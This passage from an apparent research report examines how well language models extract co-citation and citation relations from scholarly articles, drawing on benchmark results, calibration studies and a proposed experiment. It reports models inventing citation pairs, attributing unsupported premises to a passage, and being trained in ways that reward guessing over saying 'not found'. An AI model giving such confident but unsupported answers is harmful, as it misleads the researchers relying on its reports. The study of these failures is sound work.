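A program that recovers each reference with probability 0.95, independently of the others, recovers about 90% of co-cited pairs (0.95²). But real errors are often not independent. If a program recovers a share r of a document's references, it recovers close to r² of that document's pairs. Across documents of equal length, the average of r² is the square of the average r plus the variance of r, so for the same average r, the program recovers more pairs when r varies more between documents. For example, a program that loses every reference in one document out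 of twenty and makes no other mistakes recovers 95% of both the references and the pairs.

Documents differ in length, however, and long bibliographies are the most likely to be cut off. An article with 75 references has 2,775 pairs, more than six times as many as one with 30. If a program processes nine articles with 30 references each and one with 75, losing the long list removes 22% of the references but 41% of the pairs.

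Extracting passage-level pairs also requires linking in-text markers to the right references. GROBID linked 70% of the markers correctly in the PubMed Central test and 82% in the bioRxiv test. If the errors were independent, it would link both markers of a pair correctly only 48% and 66% of the time. The true figures are probably higher, since errors tend to affect markers in the same bracket together. But even with a perfect reference list, many passage-level pairs would be missing.

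Combining many documents helps filter out random errors. Suppose 50 articles cite Adler, and a program adds one false reference to each, picking it at random from 10,000 works that none of them cites. This creates 50 false pairs with Adler, but the chance that two or more of them involve the same work is only about 12%. An analyst who keeps only the pairs found in at least two articles will therefore usually discard all 50. This rule also discards every true pair that occurs in only one article. If the program recovers 90% of pairs, the rule also loses about a fifth of the true pairs that occur in exactly two articles.

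The same rule does not filter out an error that repeats. If the program adds the same work by Dahl to every fifth article that cites Adler, the false pair appears in 10 of the 50 articles and passes easily. With 500 articles it would appear in 100, so more data makes the false pair look better supported. GPT-5's pairing of Price with Merton would be such an error if the model also made it for other articles that cite Price, which Simons did not test.

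## Can models track citation relations across long texts?

A model has to connect details from different parts of a long text to extract passage-level co-citations or to say which of several articles cite one another. In tests of models from 2024 and 2025, most did this poorly when they read full articles and much better when they received the same facts in short tables. These tests cover citations between articles, which are related to co-citations but not the same.

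### Why a relation is harder than a list

A program can list references by going through a bibliography one entry at a time, and a mistake in one entry usually doesn't affect the others. To extract a passage-level co-citation, a model must find a marker for each of the two works, match both markers to the right references, and confirm that both are in the same passage. A marker such as "[12]" contains no information about the work it cites, and the work's title may appear thirty pages later.

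Ruling out a co-citation takes more work than confirming one. One passage that cites both Adler and Costa is enough to show that a document co-cites them. To rule it out, a reader has to find every passage that cites Adler and check that none also cites Costa. If an article cites Adler in five places and a model finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all five only 59% of the time. In the other cases, a "no" is based on an incomplete search but looks the same as one based on a complete search.

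*More of the same?* (2026), a study of papers with matching passages, labels a pair of papers "no detected citation linkage" when its searches find nothing, but does not treat that label as proof that one paper doesn't cite the other. A request for all of a work's co-citations, like the one GPT-5 answered wrongly, requires a passage to support each reported pair and a complete search to support the claim that there are no others.

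### Questions about citations among full articles

In *SciTrek*, Li, Gurung and colleagues (2025) tested language models on collections of scientific articles. They chose two well-cited articles in each of eight subjects and followed the citation links around them, which gave 662 articles with full text. They converted the PDFs to text and joined the articles into collections of 64K, 128K, 512K and 1M tokens, where K is 1,024. A 128K collection contains about six articles on average, and a 1M collection about 46.

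For each collection, the researchers put the titles, authors and references into a small database, with one table recording which articles in the collection cite which others. They wrote question templates in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and ran the queries to get the correct answers. A language model turned each query into an English question, and the researchers kept the question only if translating it back into SQL gave the same answer. The test set has 2,121 questions.

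One of the sample questions asks how many articles cite no others in the collection, although at least one other cites them. An equivalent query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM articles
WHERE article_id IN (SELECT article_id_cited FROM citing_cited)
  AND article_id NOT IN (SELECT article_id_citing FROM citing_cited)
```

The answer in the sample is 2. A smaller, invented collection has four articles, by Adler, Brandt, Costa and Dahl. Brandt cites Adler, Costa cites Adler and Brandt, and Dahl has no links to the others. Only Adler meets both conditions, so the answer is 1. To work this out from the text, a model has to search each of the four bibliographies for the other three titles, which makes 12 checks.

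Among n articles there are n(n−1) possible citation links to check, which is 30 for six articles and 2,070 for 46. Going from six articles to 46 makes the text about eight times as long but multiplies the number of possible links by 69. If a model judges each link correctly with probability 0.999, again independently, it gets all 30 right 97% of the time but all 2,070 right only 13% of the time.

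A model can also reach the correct count from incorrect relations. If it wrongly identifies Adler as citing Dahl, it excludes Adler and counts Dahl instead, and its answer is still 1.

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly. "Text" means the model read the full articles, and "tables" means it received only the database tables. A dash means the collection did not fit into the model's context window or, for Gemini, that the test would have cost too much.

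| Model | Released | 64K, text | 64K, tables | 128K, text | 128K, tables | 1M, text | 1M, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 61.0 | 95.2 | 46.5 | 87.8 | – | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | July 2025 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 86.2 | – | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 41.7 | 91.7 | 26.0 | 83.5 | – | 31.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 21.1 | 69.3 | 11.7 | 53.8 | 2.5 | 16.1 |

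OpenAI's o4-mini did best of the thirteen models, scoring 46.5% at 128K tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the collections grew, and GPT-4.1 answered only 2.5% of the questions correctly at 1M tokens. Models that reasoned step by step did much better than those that answered directly. At 64K tokens, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 53.3% and the direct version 5.4%. The results probably understate what Gemini could do, because the researchers limited its reasoning to 512 tokens.

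Exact match gives a score of zero to a list with even one wrong element. Under F1, which gives partial credit, o4-mini's score at 128K tokens rises to 63.8%.

These figures also include questions about titles and authors. Li, Gurung and colleagues broke down the six best models' 128K results by topic and found that the models scored lowest on citation questions (which articles cite one another and how many references an article has).

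Models also did poorly on questions with negation. The test set has 132 questions with words such as "not" or "never", and the best model, again o4-mini, answered 18.9% of them correctly. On the 94 that ask about citation or authorship relations, o4-mini scored 5.3%, and no model without extra training scored above 6.4%. Such questions usually require the exhaustive search described above.

Some of the questions were faulty. Li, Gurung and colleagues had three people answer each of 120 sampled questions from the tables. At least two of the three agreed with the official answer on only 74% of the relational questions, and 3 of those 19 questions were ambiguous. That is too few ambiguous questions to explain scores near 5%, unless ambiguity is much more common among the negated questions.

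The researchers also read the written reasoning of three open-weight models on questions that every model had failed. The models usually planned their answers soundly but relied on incorrect facts. A model would state a specific but wrong number of references for an article, then reason correctly from that number.

### What the gain from tables shows

Replacing the articles with tables raised o4-mini's score at 128K tokens from 46.5% to 87.8%. The questions were the same, so the model could do most of the counting and logic. Li, Gurung and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is extracting and keeping track of information in long texts.

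However, the tables average only about 2K tokens, leave out everything irrelevant, and already match each reference to its article, so the gain doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from length, extraction, or matching. Hiding the tables in 128K tokens of unrelated text would help separate these causes. If o4-mini still scored near 88%, length alone could not explain its failures.

Another of their experiments suggests that extraction is hard even in short passages. An older Qwen model read the articles in chunks of 16K tokens and filled in the tables, and a database then ran a query that the same model had written. With the correct tables, this method answered 87% to 91% of the questions. With the extracted tables, its score fell from 38.4% at 64K tokens to 25.6% at 1M. This was a much smaller relative drop than GPT-4.1's, so computing relations in code seems to preserve accuracy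 better as collections grow.

Even with tables, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 91.7% on the smallest collections to 31.5% on the largest. The model evidently had trouble keeping track of many relations even in a short input, at least when its reasoning was so limited.

Training partly corrects this weakness. After Li, Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 7,703 SciTrek questions, its score on relational questions rose from 5.2% to 36.6%. A Qwen3 model almost sixty times as large scored 36.8% without this training. The training and test questions share some articles and templates, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with them. A later paper, *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026), uses SciTrek's metadata as a short substitute for the full articles.

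### The citation tasks in Loong

An older benchmark asks about citations more directly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Leave No Document Behind*, introduced Loong, a set of 1,600 questions about collections of financial reports, legal cases and academic papers. Its 400 questions about academic papers all concern citations, and they come in two forms:

- In 270 questions, the model receives several papers and must say which of them a given paper cites and which cite it. In the published example, the correct answer names two cited papers and one citing paper.
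- In the other 130, the model must find the longest chain in which each paper cites the one before it. The chain in the published example has three papers. Missing one link can break a chain, and inventing one can lengthen it.

GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 100. Wang, Chen and colleagues report scores only for broader categories. Questions of the first form make up 42% of a category called clustering, where the best models of 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered only 9% of the questions perfectly. Gemini's average grade in this category fell from 56 for texts of 10K to 50K tokens to 36 for texts of 200K to 250K. GPT-4o's fell from 57 to 30, partly because its context window held only 128K tokens and the researchers left out documents that didn't fit.

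Citation chains belong to the "chain of reasoning" category, in which Gemini's average grade fell from 71 for the shortest texts to 58 for texts of 100K to 200K tokens, then rose to 69 for the longest. The rise is weak evidence about citations, because only 6 of the 57 questions with the longest texts were citation chains.

Two later papers give scores for Loong's academic questions alone. Li, Gurung and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open-weight model from 2025, on 119 of these questions with texts of up to 128K tokens, and it averaged 49.2 out of 100. *EnSI-RAG* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.5 with the smaller Qwen3-32B. Its system extracts facts such as "paper A cites paper B" and stores each with a link to its source passage. To answer a question, it uses the stored facts to find the relevant passages and gives only those to the model.

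The two papers used different samples of questions, so the 42-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the stored facts. But it fits the SciTrek results, in which models also did better once someone had collected the relations for them.

### Newer models and longer texts

The SciTrek scores come from models released between December 2024 and July 2025. Stronger models have appeared since, so 46.5% is not the limit of what models can do in late 2026. Two tests from 2026 used newer models, but neither measured how well they identify which papers cite which.

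*ResearchQA* (2026) compared eight systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about scientific papers. Every system scored at least 0.70 for citation accuracy on questions that need only one passage, but scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 on questions that require combining several. This measure covers the citations a system gives as evidence for its own answers, not the references in the papers. Even so, the results suggest that connecting passages is harder than finding one.

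In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) planted trails of invented facts in large collections of recent papers. To answer a question, a model had to find a fact in one paper or connect facts from two or more. At 10 million tokens, the open-weight model Qwen-3.8-27B scored 19.8 out of 100. It scored 29.1 with a method that selects a small part of the text for the model to attend to at each step. Ten million tokens is far more than the model officially supports, and far longer than any article.

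### Linking markers to references

SciTrek and Loong don't require in-text markers, because a model can check whether one article cites another by looking for the cited article's title in the bibliography. However, a model needs the markers to identify passage-level co-citations.

*SCALAR* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this step. The researchers hid a citation in a paper accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and asked models which of four works from the paper's own reference list belonged there. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort chose correctly 96% of the time, and GPT-4o 72%. In over 70% of the errors they examined, the model had picked a work on a similar topic or with similar methods.

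Scores were much lower when models had to match four hidden citations to four works. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.43 and GPT-5 scored 0.39, while random guessing would score about 0.25. The low scores are surprising because a model that fills single gaps correctly 96% of the time should fill all four correctly about 85% of the time if its errors are independent. GPT-5 also did about as well on the hard questions as on the easy ones. The format or the scoring may have lowered the results.

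SCALAR removes the reference list and hides the citation marker, so a model has to infer which work would fit the passage. A model that extracts citations must instead report the work the author actually cited, even if another would fit better. Skill at SCALAR's task could even encourage false relations, because a model that fails to find a marker may substitute a plausible guess. SCALAR also leaves out grouped citations such as "(Adler 1961; Brandt 1964)", which are the clearest passage-level co-citations, because several answers could be correct there.

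Even when citation markers are visible, software can fail to link them to references. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026), a study of computational linguistics papers, used GROBID to make these links. Some links were missing, either because GROBID misread the paper or because the paper contained an incorrectly formatted marker. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

*Assay-Aware BindingDB* (2026) describes a system for collecting data on how strongly molecules bind. A language model reads the number in each citation marker, and ordinary code looks up that number in the bibliography. According to the paper, this "essentially eliminates citation hallucination". The lookup ensures that every reference comes from the document. But if the model reads "[12]" as "[13]", the code returns a real reference that the passage doesn't cite, and any co-citation pair formed from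 it may be false.

### From many articles to one

These scores can't be used to estimate how accurately a model extracts co-citations from a single PDF. A SciTrek article averages about 23K tokens, much less than even the smallest SciTrek collection, so length should be less of a problem. But the answer is much longer. Six articles have 30 possible citation links among them, while the references of a single article can form more than a thousand document-level pairs. Many SciTrek questions require only a number or a short list, and even the longer lists don't consist of co-cited pairs.

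SciTrek's database could provide a test of document-level co-citation with little extra work. Joining the table of citations to itself on the citing article gives every pair of works in the collection that some article cites together. For passage-level pairs, the database would also have to record the position of each citation marker in the text. The publisher's XML that Colavizza and colleagues used contains the necessary sections, paragraphs and citations, so researchers could build an answer key from it, give a model the PDF of the same article, and check every pair the model reports.

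## Why would a model report a citation that is not there?

GPT-5's false pairs have at least four possible explanations. The model may have filled in works that scholars usually cite together, or the question may have led it to name more works than it had found. It may have failed to detect that no passage cites both works. Its training may also have rewarded guessing over answering "not found". More than one of these explanations may be true. The evidence for all four is mostly indirect because it comes from models that wrote citations from memory, solved word problems or compared poems, rather than extracting co-citations from a document.

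### Works that usually appear together

If much of the literature that cites Price also cites Merton, a model trained on that literature will tend to associate the two names. When it describes an article that cites Price but not Merton, it may add Merton because the two are often cited together. Such errors would involve real, well-known works and would look plausible to a specialist.

Models seem to have learned which works belong in the same bibliography. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references from memory. They discarded suggestions that they could not find in SciSciNet, a database of publications. For each paper, they built a network of the remaining works, using the citations between them recorded in SciSciNet as links.

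A classifier given only the structure of these networks could tell GPT-4o's from the real ones with about 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 93% when it compared GPT-4o's networks with shuffled ones, in which each paper received references taken from other papers in its field. GPT-4o evidently did more than pick works from the right field, since its suggestions cite one another in much the same pattern as the references that human authors choose. With embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of the titles, accuracy against the real lists rose to 83%, and a neural network that combined embeddings with links reached 93%. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were similar, with titles distinguishing its lists from the real ones better than structure did.

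Models seem to memorize a work's details better when other texts mention it more often. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Nineteen did not exist. For the other 81, the more citations a work had, the more closely the model's record resembled the real one (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Niimi found that the records were almost verbatim for works with more than about 1,000 citations. But he measured resemblance with embeddings, which can be nearly identical even if a page number is wrong. His average scores imply that only about a quarter of the records in the more-cited half were correct in every detail.

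Merton's best-known works have far more than 1,000 citations. A model that added him from memory would therefore probably name a real work.

Models seem to remember the links between works less well. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) gave gpt-4.1-mini the authors, title and year of 50 publications about COVID-19 and asked for up to 20 works that cite each one. The citation index Dimensions supplied 638 such works. The model returned 53, and none matched those from Dimensions.

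This result mostly reflects omissions, since the model returned no citing works for 36 of the 50 publications. Some of the 638 works were probably too new for the model to know. Two that Boudourides gives as examples have identifiers that point to 2025 and 2026, whereas Niimi gives June 2024 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4.1, the larger model in the same family. Boudourides does not report how many of the 638 are that recent. The 53 works that the model did return may also include real citing works that the index missed.

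In another test, closer to the Price and Merton error, Boudourides asked the same model who had influenced each of about 1,500 nineteenth-century philosophers. It supplied 424 names, of which 380 (90%) appeared in neither of the two databases he checked. Some of these were still reasonable answers. For Carl Stumpf, the model named his teacher, Franz Brentano, while the main database listed Bernard Bolzano. Brentano is a sensible answer to a question about history, even though it does not match the database. Someone who pairs Price with Merton may likewise be right about the field even if they are wrong about the article.

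An older test shows the same gap between pattern and detail. Le Merrer and Tredan (2025), in *LLMs Hallucinate Graphs Too*, asked 21 models to list from memory the links in Zachary's karate club, a standard example network of 34 people and 78 friendships. None reproduced the network exactly. One model returned the right number of people but only 64 friendships, and it linked nearly everyone to the same two people.

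These studies suggest that models reproduce typical citation patterns more reliably than actual links. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and tasks. More importantly, none of the models was given a document to read. A model given the PDF has less need for memory and may rely on the text instead. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Xie and colleagues, which found that models adopt outside evidence when it is coherent and convincing. But an article that never cites Price and Merton together doesn't state that the link is absent, so it gives the model no such evidence to adopt in place of the link it would otherwise predict.

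Anyone with a citation index could partly test the memory explanation, which predicts that other documents co-cite the falsely paired works more often than randomly chosen pairs from the same reference list. If they don't, memory is probably not the cause.

### Questions that assume an answer

If a question assumes something that the text doesn't contain, a model may accept it. In Madiraju's opening example, a model reads a passage about the Normans that doesn't mention how many settlements they controlled. The model says so when asked for the number. But when asked for the total population "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants", it answers 4,800.

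Madiraju tested this with arithmetic problems and four fairly small models, the largest with 26 billion parameters. He added an unsupported premise to each question. Some premises supplied a usable number, such as the price at which a character named Jones sells an item. Others, such as Jones's birthplace, were useless for the calculation. When the premise was usable, the models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to point out that the question was unanswerable. One model, told only where Jones was born, objected that the problem contained no financial information. When given an invented price of $3 instead, it multiplied by 14 and answered $42.

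A second comparison is closer to document extraction. Madiraju took facts missing from a passage and either asked about them or asserted them in the question. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, noted that the passage did not support an answer in 95% of cases when he asked, but in only 53% when he asserted. The two Qwen models he tested on these passages did so at least 94% of the time either way. Some answers attributed the invented premise to the passage with the words "The passage states", which misreports the contents of a document, as a false relation does.

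These results don't prove that the models were unable to check. Madiraju never told them to reject unsupported premises, and people in conversation often accept a premise for the sake of argument. The effect on how often models flagged the problem was also smaller in the larger model of each family. An instruction to use only the document might remove much of the effect.

Madiraju's experiments concern premises in the question, not output fields that a model must fill. Niimi and Boudourides offer some hints about fields, though neither set out to study them. Niimi asked for five papers per topic, and GPT-4.1 supplied all 100, 19 of which did not exist. Boudourides asked for "up to 20" citing works, and gpt-4.1-mini usually returned an empty list. Asking for a fixed number may encourage invention more than setting an upper limit does, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

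Letting a model leave a field blank evidently does not stop it from giving unsupported answers. In the test on philosophers, the prompt told the model to leave the field for influences empty if it did not know. It did so for at least 1,100 philosophers, but 90% of the names it did supply were unsupported. Madiraju also asked Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, and its correct rejections of contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%. He tried only one such prompt on one model, so a better-worded prompt might still help.

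If models report false pairs because the question implies that there are groupings to find, those pairs should become rarer when the question is neutral and allows "none" as an answer.

### The difficulty of noticing an absence

To reject a pairing of Price with Merton, a model has to detect that no passage cites both. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models detect omissions. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code, then showed 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. A simple program could answer without error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, and GPT-4.1 had 49%.

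Models found added lines far more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted sentences from *Harry Potter* into the poems, three models identified them with an F1 of about 99.5%. The same models scored 74%, 33% and 30% at finding lines missing from poems.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models have difficulty noticing deletions because of the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no position in the text for the model to attend to. As evidence, they put a "missing line" marker wherever they had removed something, and GPT-4.1-mini's average score rose from 36% to 52%. This result is consistent with their idea but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause of the difficulty.

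The models in AbsenceBench date from early 2025 or before, but two studies from August 2026 found the same imbalance in other tasks. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked models to score medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each flawed note was paired with an intact version, and the researchers counted how often a model scored the flawed one lower. Models did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission (chance is 50%). Models did better if they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but even the better version of this procedure caught only 37% of the notes with omissions.

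*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar test with lists of correct answers. Three Qwen models identified 71% to 86% of the wrong entries that researchers had added, but only 10% to 38% of the correct entries that the researchers had removed. The largest model recovered the most missing entries, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions to lists that were already complete.

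These studies support the absence explanation only indirectly, because they mostly measure whether a model notices that true items are missing, whereas a false relation is an extra item in the model's own answer. Models are fairly good at spotting unsupported additions, so GPT-5 might have caught its false pairs if it had been asked to check them. Co-citations may be harder to check than medical notes, though, because no line of the 1975 article contradicts the pairing of Price with Merton in the way that a line of the transcript contradicts an altered dose in a note.

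GPT-5 could detect an absence when it had a specific work to look for. For example, it identified that Gilbert and Woolgar do not credit Price with the distinction. If detecting absences is the difficulty, it is more likely to arise when the model has to generate the candidate works itself.

### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and a blank scores zero, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. In the paper's example, two models differ only in how they respond when an answer is uncertain. Model A outputs "I don't know", while Model B guesses. B scores higher on most benchmarks, so developers who train models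 to do well on benchmarks will tend to produce models like B.

Reference extraction benchmarks usually report F1, which penalises false items but can still reward guesses that are more likely false than true. Suppose a document contains 10 co-cited pairs and a model reports eight, all correct. Its F1 is 2·8/(8 + 10), or 0.89. Adding a ninth pair raises the score to 0.95 if the pair is true and lowers it to 0.84 if it is false, so a guess improves the expected score if it has more than a 44% chance of being true. If scoring instead added one point for a true pair and subtracted three for a false one, that chance would have to exceed 75%.

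Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors arise before anyone scores the model's answers, in the initial training on large amounts of text. They relate writing correct statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid:

error rate in generated statements ≳ 2 × error rate in judging statements

The judging test contains equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. A model that misjudges 10% of them should make errors in at least about 20% of the statements it generates. This approximation assumes that possible errors far outnumber valid statements and that the model's probabilities match its training data reasonably well. It applies before any later training meant to reduce errors.

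Facts that appear in few texts are especially hard for models to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training. Similarly, few texts besides an article itself are likely to record which works it cites together in a passage. But co-citations are less arbitrary than birthdays, because authors tend to cite related works together. A model can therefore guess them better than chance, which makes guessing more rewarding.

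The theory fits a model that answers from memory better than one that reads a PDF. *Innovation* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of the training texts. "Scholars cite Price and Merton together" could meet that standard even if Chubin and Moitra's article does not cite them together. The 2025 version, however, covers answers to prompts, including answers that contradict them. One of its examples is a model that miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the word is in the question.

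Boudourides's empty lists are evidence against the claim that models always guess. Incentives also can't explain why a model guesses Merton instead of someone else. The incentive explanation would be doubtful if a model trained with heavy penalties for false answers reported as many false relations as an otherwise identical model trained without them.

### Applying the explanations to Price and Merton

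The model's memory best explains which names appeared, since it would be likely to list authors such as Merton and the Coles alongside Price for an article on citations. But the names could also have come from any of the three PDFs, including the 1975 article itself.

The model could have truthfully filled the required field in Simons's prompt with MacRae alone, so the prompt's wording does not fully explain the false citation. But the field's description asked for "Groupings with other sources", and the plural may have made a single name look incomplete.

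GPT-5 did well when it was told which works to look for but got the co-citations wrong, perhaps because finding them required a harder search. A general tendency to guess could explain this difference only if GPT-5 was less certain about the co-citations, since the same model with the same training answered all the questions.

A combination of causes seems most likely. The question asked what was cited alongside Price without naming any candidates, the model found MacRae but did not search every passage, and it added authors who usually appear with Price. Its training may have made it more willing to report them without proof. A disagreement about how close two citations must be to count as a co-citation would also fit what Simons reports.

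### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could change one suspected cause at a time and count the false pairs. It would need perhaps 50 articles for which researchers have already listed the passage-level co-citations. For each article, the researchers would choose one cited work and ask the model which other works the article cites in the same footnote. The correct answer should be "none" for half the articles. The model should receive only the article in question, so it cannot take names from other PDFs.

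To test whether memory causes these errors, the researchers would replace every author's name and every title in the references and the running text. Invented names and titles are better replacements than arbitrary codes, because they read like real ones but don't appear in the training data. Codes, such as "W07" for Merton's work, would remove the originals most completely, but a code is also easier to search for than a surname, so fewer errors with codes would not necessarily mean that memory had caused them.

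The table lists one change for each explanation. "Price" stands for whichever work the researchers chose.

| Suspected cause | Original version | Changed version | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Real names and titles | Invented names and titles | Just as many false pairs |
| Question | "Which sources form groupings with Price?" | "List any works cited in the same footnote as Price, or write 'none'." | Just as many false pairs |
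| Difficulty of noticing absence | Plain article | Same article with every footnote that cites Price marked | Just as many false pairs |
| Reward for guessing | No scoring rule | One point for a true pair, minus three for a false one | Just as many false pairs, though only as weak evidence |

The last test is weak because a scoring rule in the prompt doesn't change how the model was trained. A proper test would require two copies of one model, trained with different penalties for false answers.

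The researchers should also count the true pairs the model reports, because a model that always answers "none" reports no false ones. They should record whether each falsely reported work appears anywhere in the article's references, to distinguish wrong pairings of listed works from works the model added.

Swapping names would be a stricter test of whether a model relies on memory. Suppose an article cites Price and a little-known author, Dahl, in one footnote, and cites Merton only in another. Researchers swap "Dahl" and "Merton" throughout, along with the titles of their works, so that the altered article cites Price with Merton. A model that reads the footnotes will report Dahl in the original and Merton in the altered version, while a model that relies on memory will tend to report Merton in both.

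Testing every combination of the four changes requires 16 versions of the task, or 800 runs for 50 articles. Simons paid about $6.24 for 120 runs, so at similar prices the experiment would cost less than $100. The combinations matter because the causes may interact. For example, if invented names reduce false pairs only when the question asks about "groupings", the likely explanation is that the wording prompts the model to add works and its memory determines which ones.

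## Do confidence and agreement between runs reveal false relations?

Before opening the PDF, a researcher might judge which co-cited pairs in a language model's list to distrust by checking how firmly the model words its answer, any probability it states for each pair, and whether repeated runs or different models agree. Agreement helps to find non-existent references in lists written from memory. It will probably work less well for false co-citations, because models can share the associations that produce them.

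### Confident wording and guessing

A model's wording helps identify false relations only if the model hedges more when it is wrong. Simons found almost no hedging in GPT-5's prediction about Gilbert and Woolgar, which was only half right. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) told ten models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but all ten still cited some that apparently did not.

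A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%.

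The GPT-6.2 figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
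| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October 2026 | 4% |

A model can have a lower rate than another and still know less. The published scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48% correctly and only 2% wrongly. Newer models also don't always guess less. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, but it rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

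These questions come without a document, so they test a model's recall rather than its ability to extract relations from text. Astra's 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of the co-citations it extracts would be false. A model that readily abstains when it lacks an answer might also be more likely to answer "none" when no footnote cites two works together, but only a test with documents could confirm that.

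### What a stated probability means

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose it reports 100 co-cited pairs and gives 50 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 50 a probability of 0.6. If 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are true, the model is perfectly calibrated. If only 35 of the first group are true, the model is overconfident about that group, because its accuracy is 0.7 rather than 0.9. The expected calibration error is the average gap between probability and accuracy across the groups, weighted by the number of pairs in each. In the overconfident case, it is (50·0.2 + 50·0)/100, or 0.10.

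A well-calibrated model may still fail to separate true pairs from false ones. A model that gives all 100 pairs a probability of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated if 75 are true, but its probabilities can't be used to identify the 25 false ones. AUC measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true pair has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The calibrated model with the two groups has an AUC of 0.70.

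More accurate models are not necessarily better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), a study of matching records that describe the same thing, notes that simple neural networks of the early 2000s were usually well calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the best networks of that time were not.

### Confidence when a model reads a document

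The closest evidence on extraction concerns invoices. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o extract fields such as dates, addresses and tax numbers, and about 27% were wrong. Kumar then compared several ways of predicting which of 267 test fields were correct, including the probability the model computes for each token, or small piece of text, as it writes. The last three rows of the table are classifiers that Kumar trained on 1,072 other fields with known answers.

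| Signal | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Agreement between two different readings | 0.828 | 0.207 |
| Comparison with the scanned text | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| All signals combined | 0.928 | 0.199 |

The first three signals gave scores that were too high. A rule that accepted every field with a score above 0.5 would have accepted nearly all of them, right or wrong. Kumar's explanation is that many errors come from the document, where the model can't detect them. If OCR turns "Brandt 1964" into "Brandt 1946", a model can copy the wrong year and assign it a high probability in every run.

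The "two different readings" come from two prompts. One asks for each field in turn and tends to produce invented values for fields the invoice lacks. The other asks the model to list what it finds and tends to miss inconspicuous fields. Because the prompts encourage different errors, agreement between them is better evidence that a value is correct than agreement between repeated runs of one prompt.

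Training accounts for some of the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Using token probabilities alone, a trained classifier reached an AUC of 0.880 by drawing on several statistics from both readings instead of one average. The combined score also ranked fields well but was poorly calibrated until Kumar adjusted it with known answers, which cut the calibration error from 0.199 to 0.034. Without retraining, the combined score's AUC fell to 0.858 on shop receipts. To get usable probabilities for co-citations, researchers would therefore probably need checked pairs from similar articles.

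Another difference between invoices and scholarly articles is that GPT-4o is unlikely to have learned the total on a particular invoice but may well have learned that scholars cite Price with Merton. A high token probability for "Merton" could reflect that association rather than anything in the PDF.

### Agreement on works named from memory
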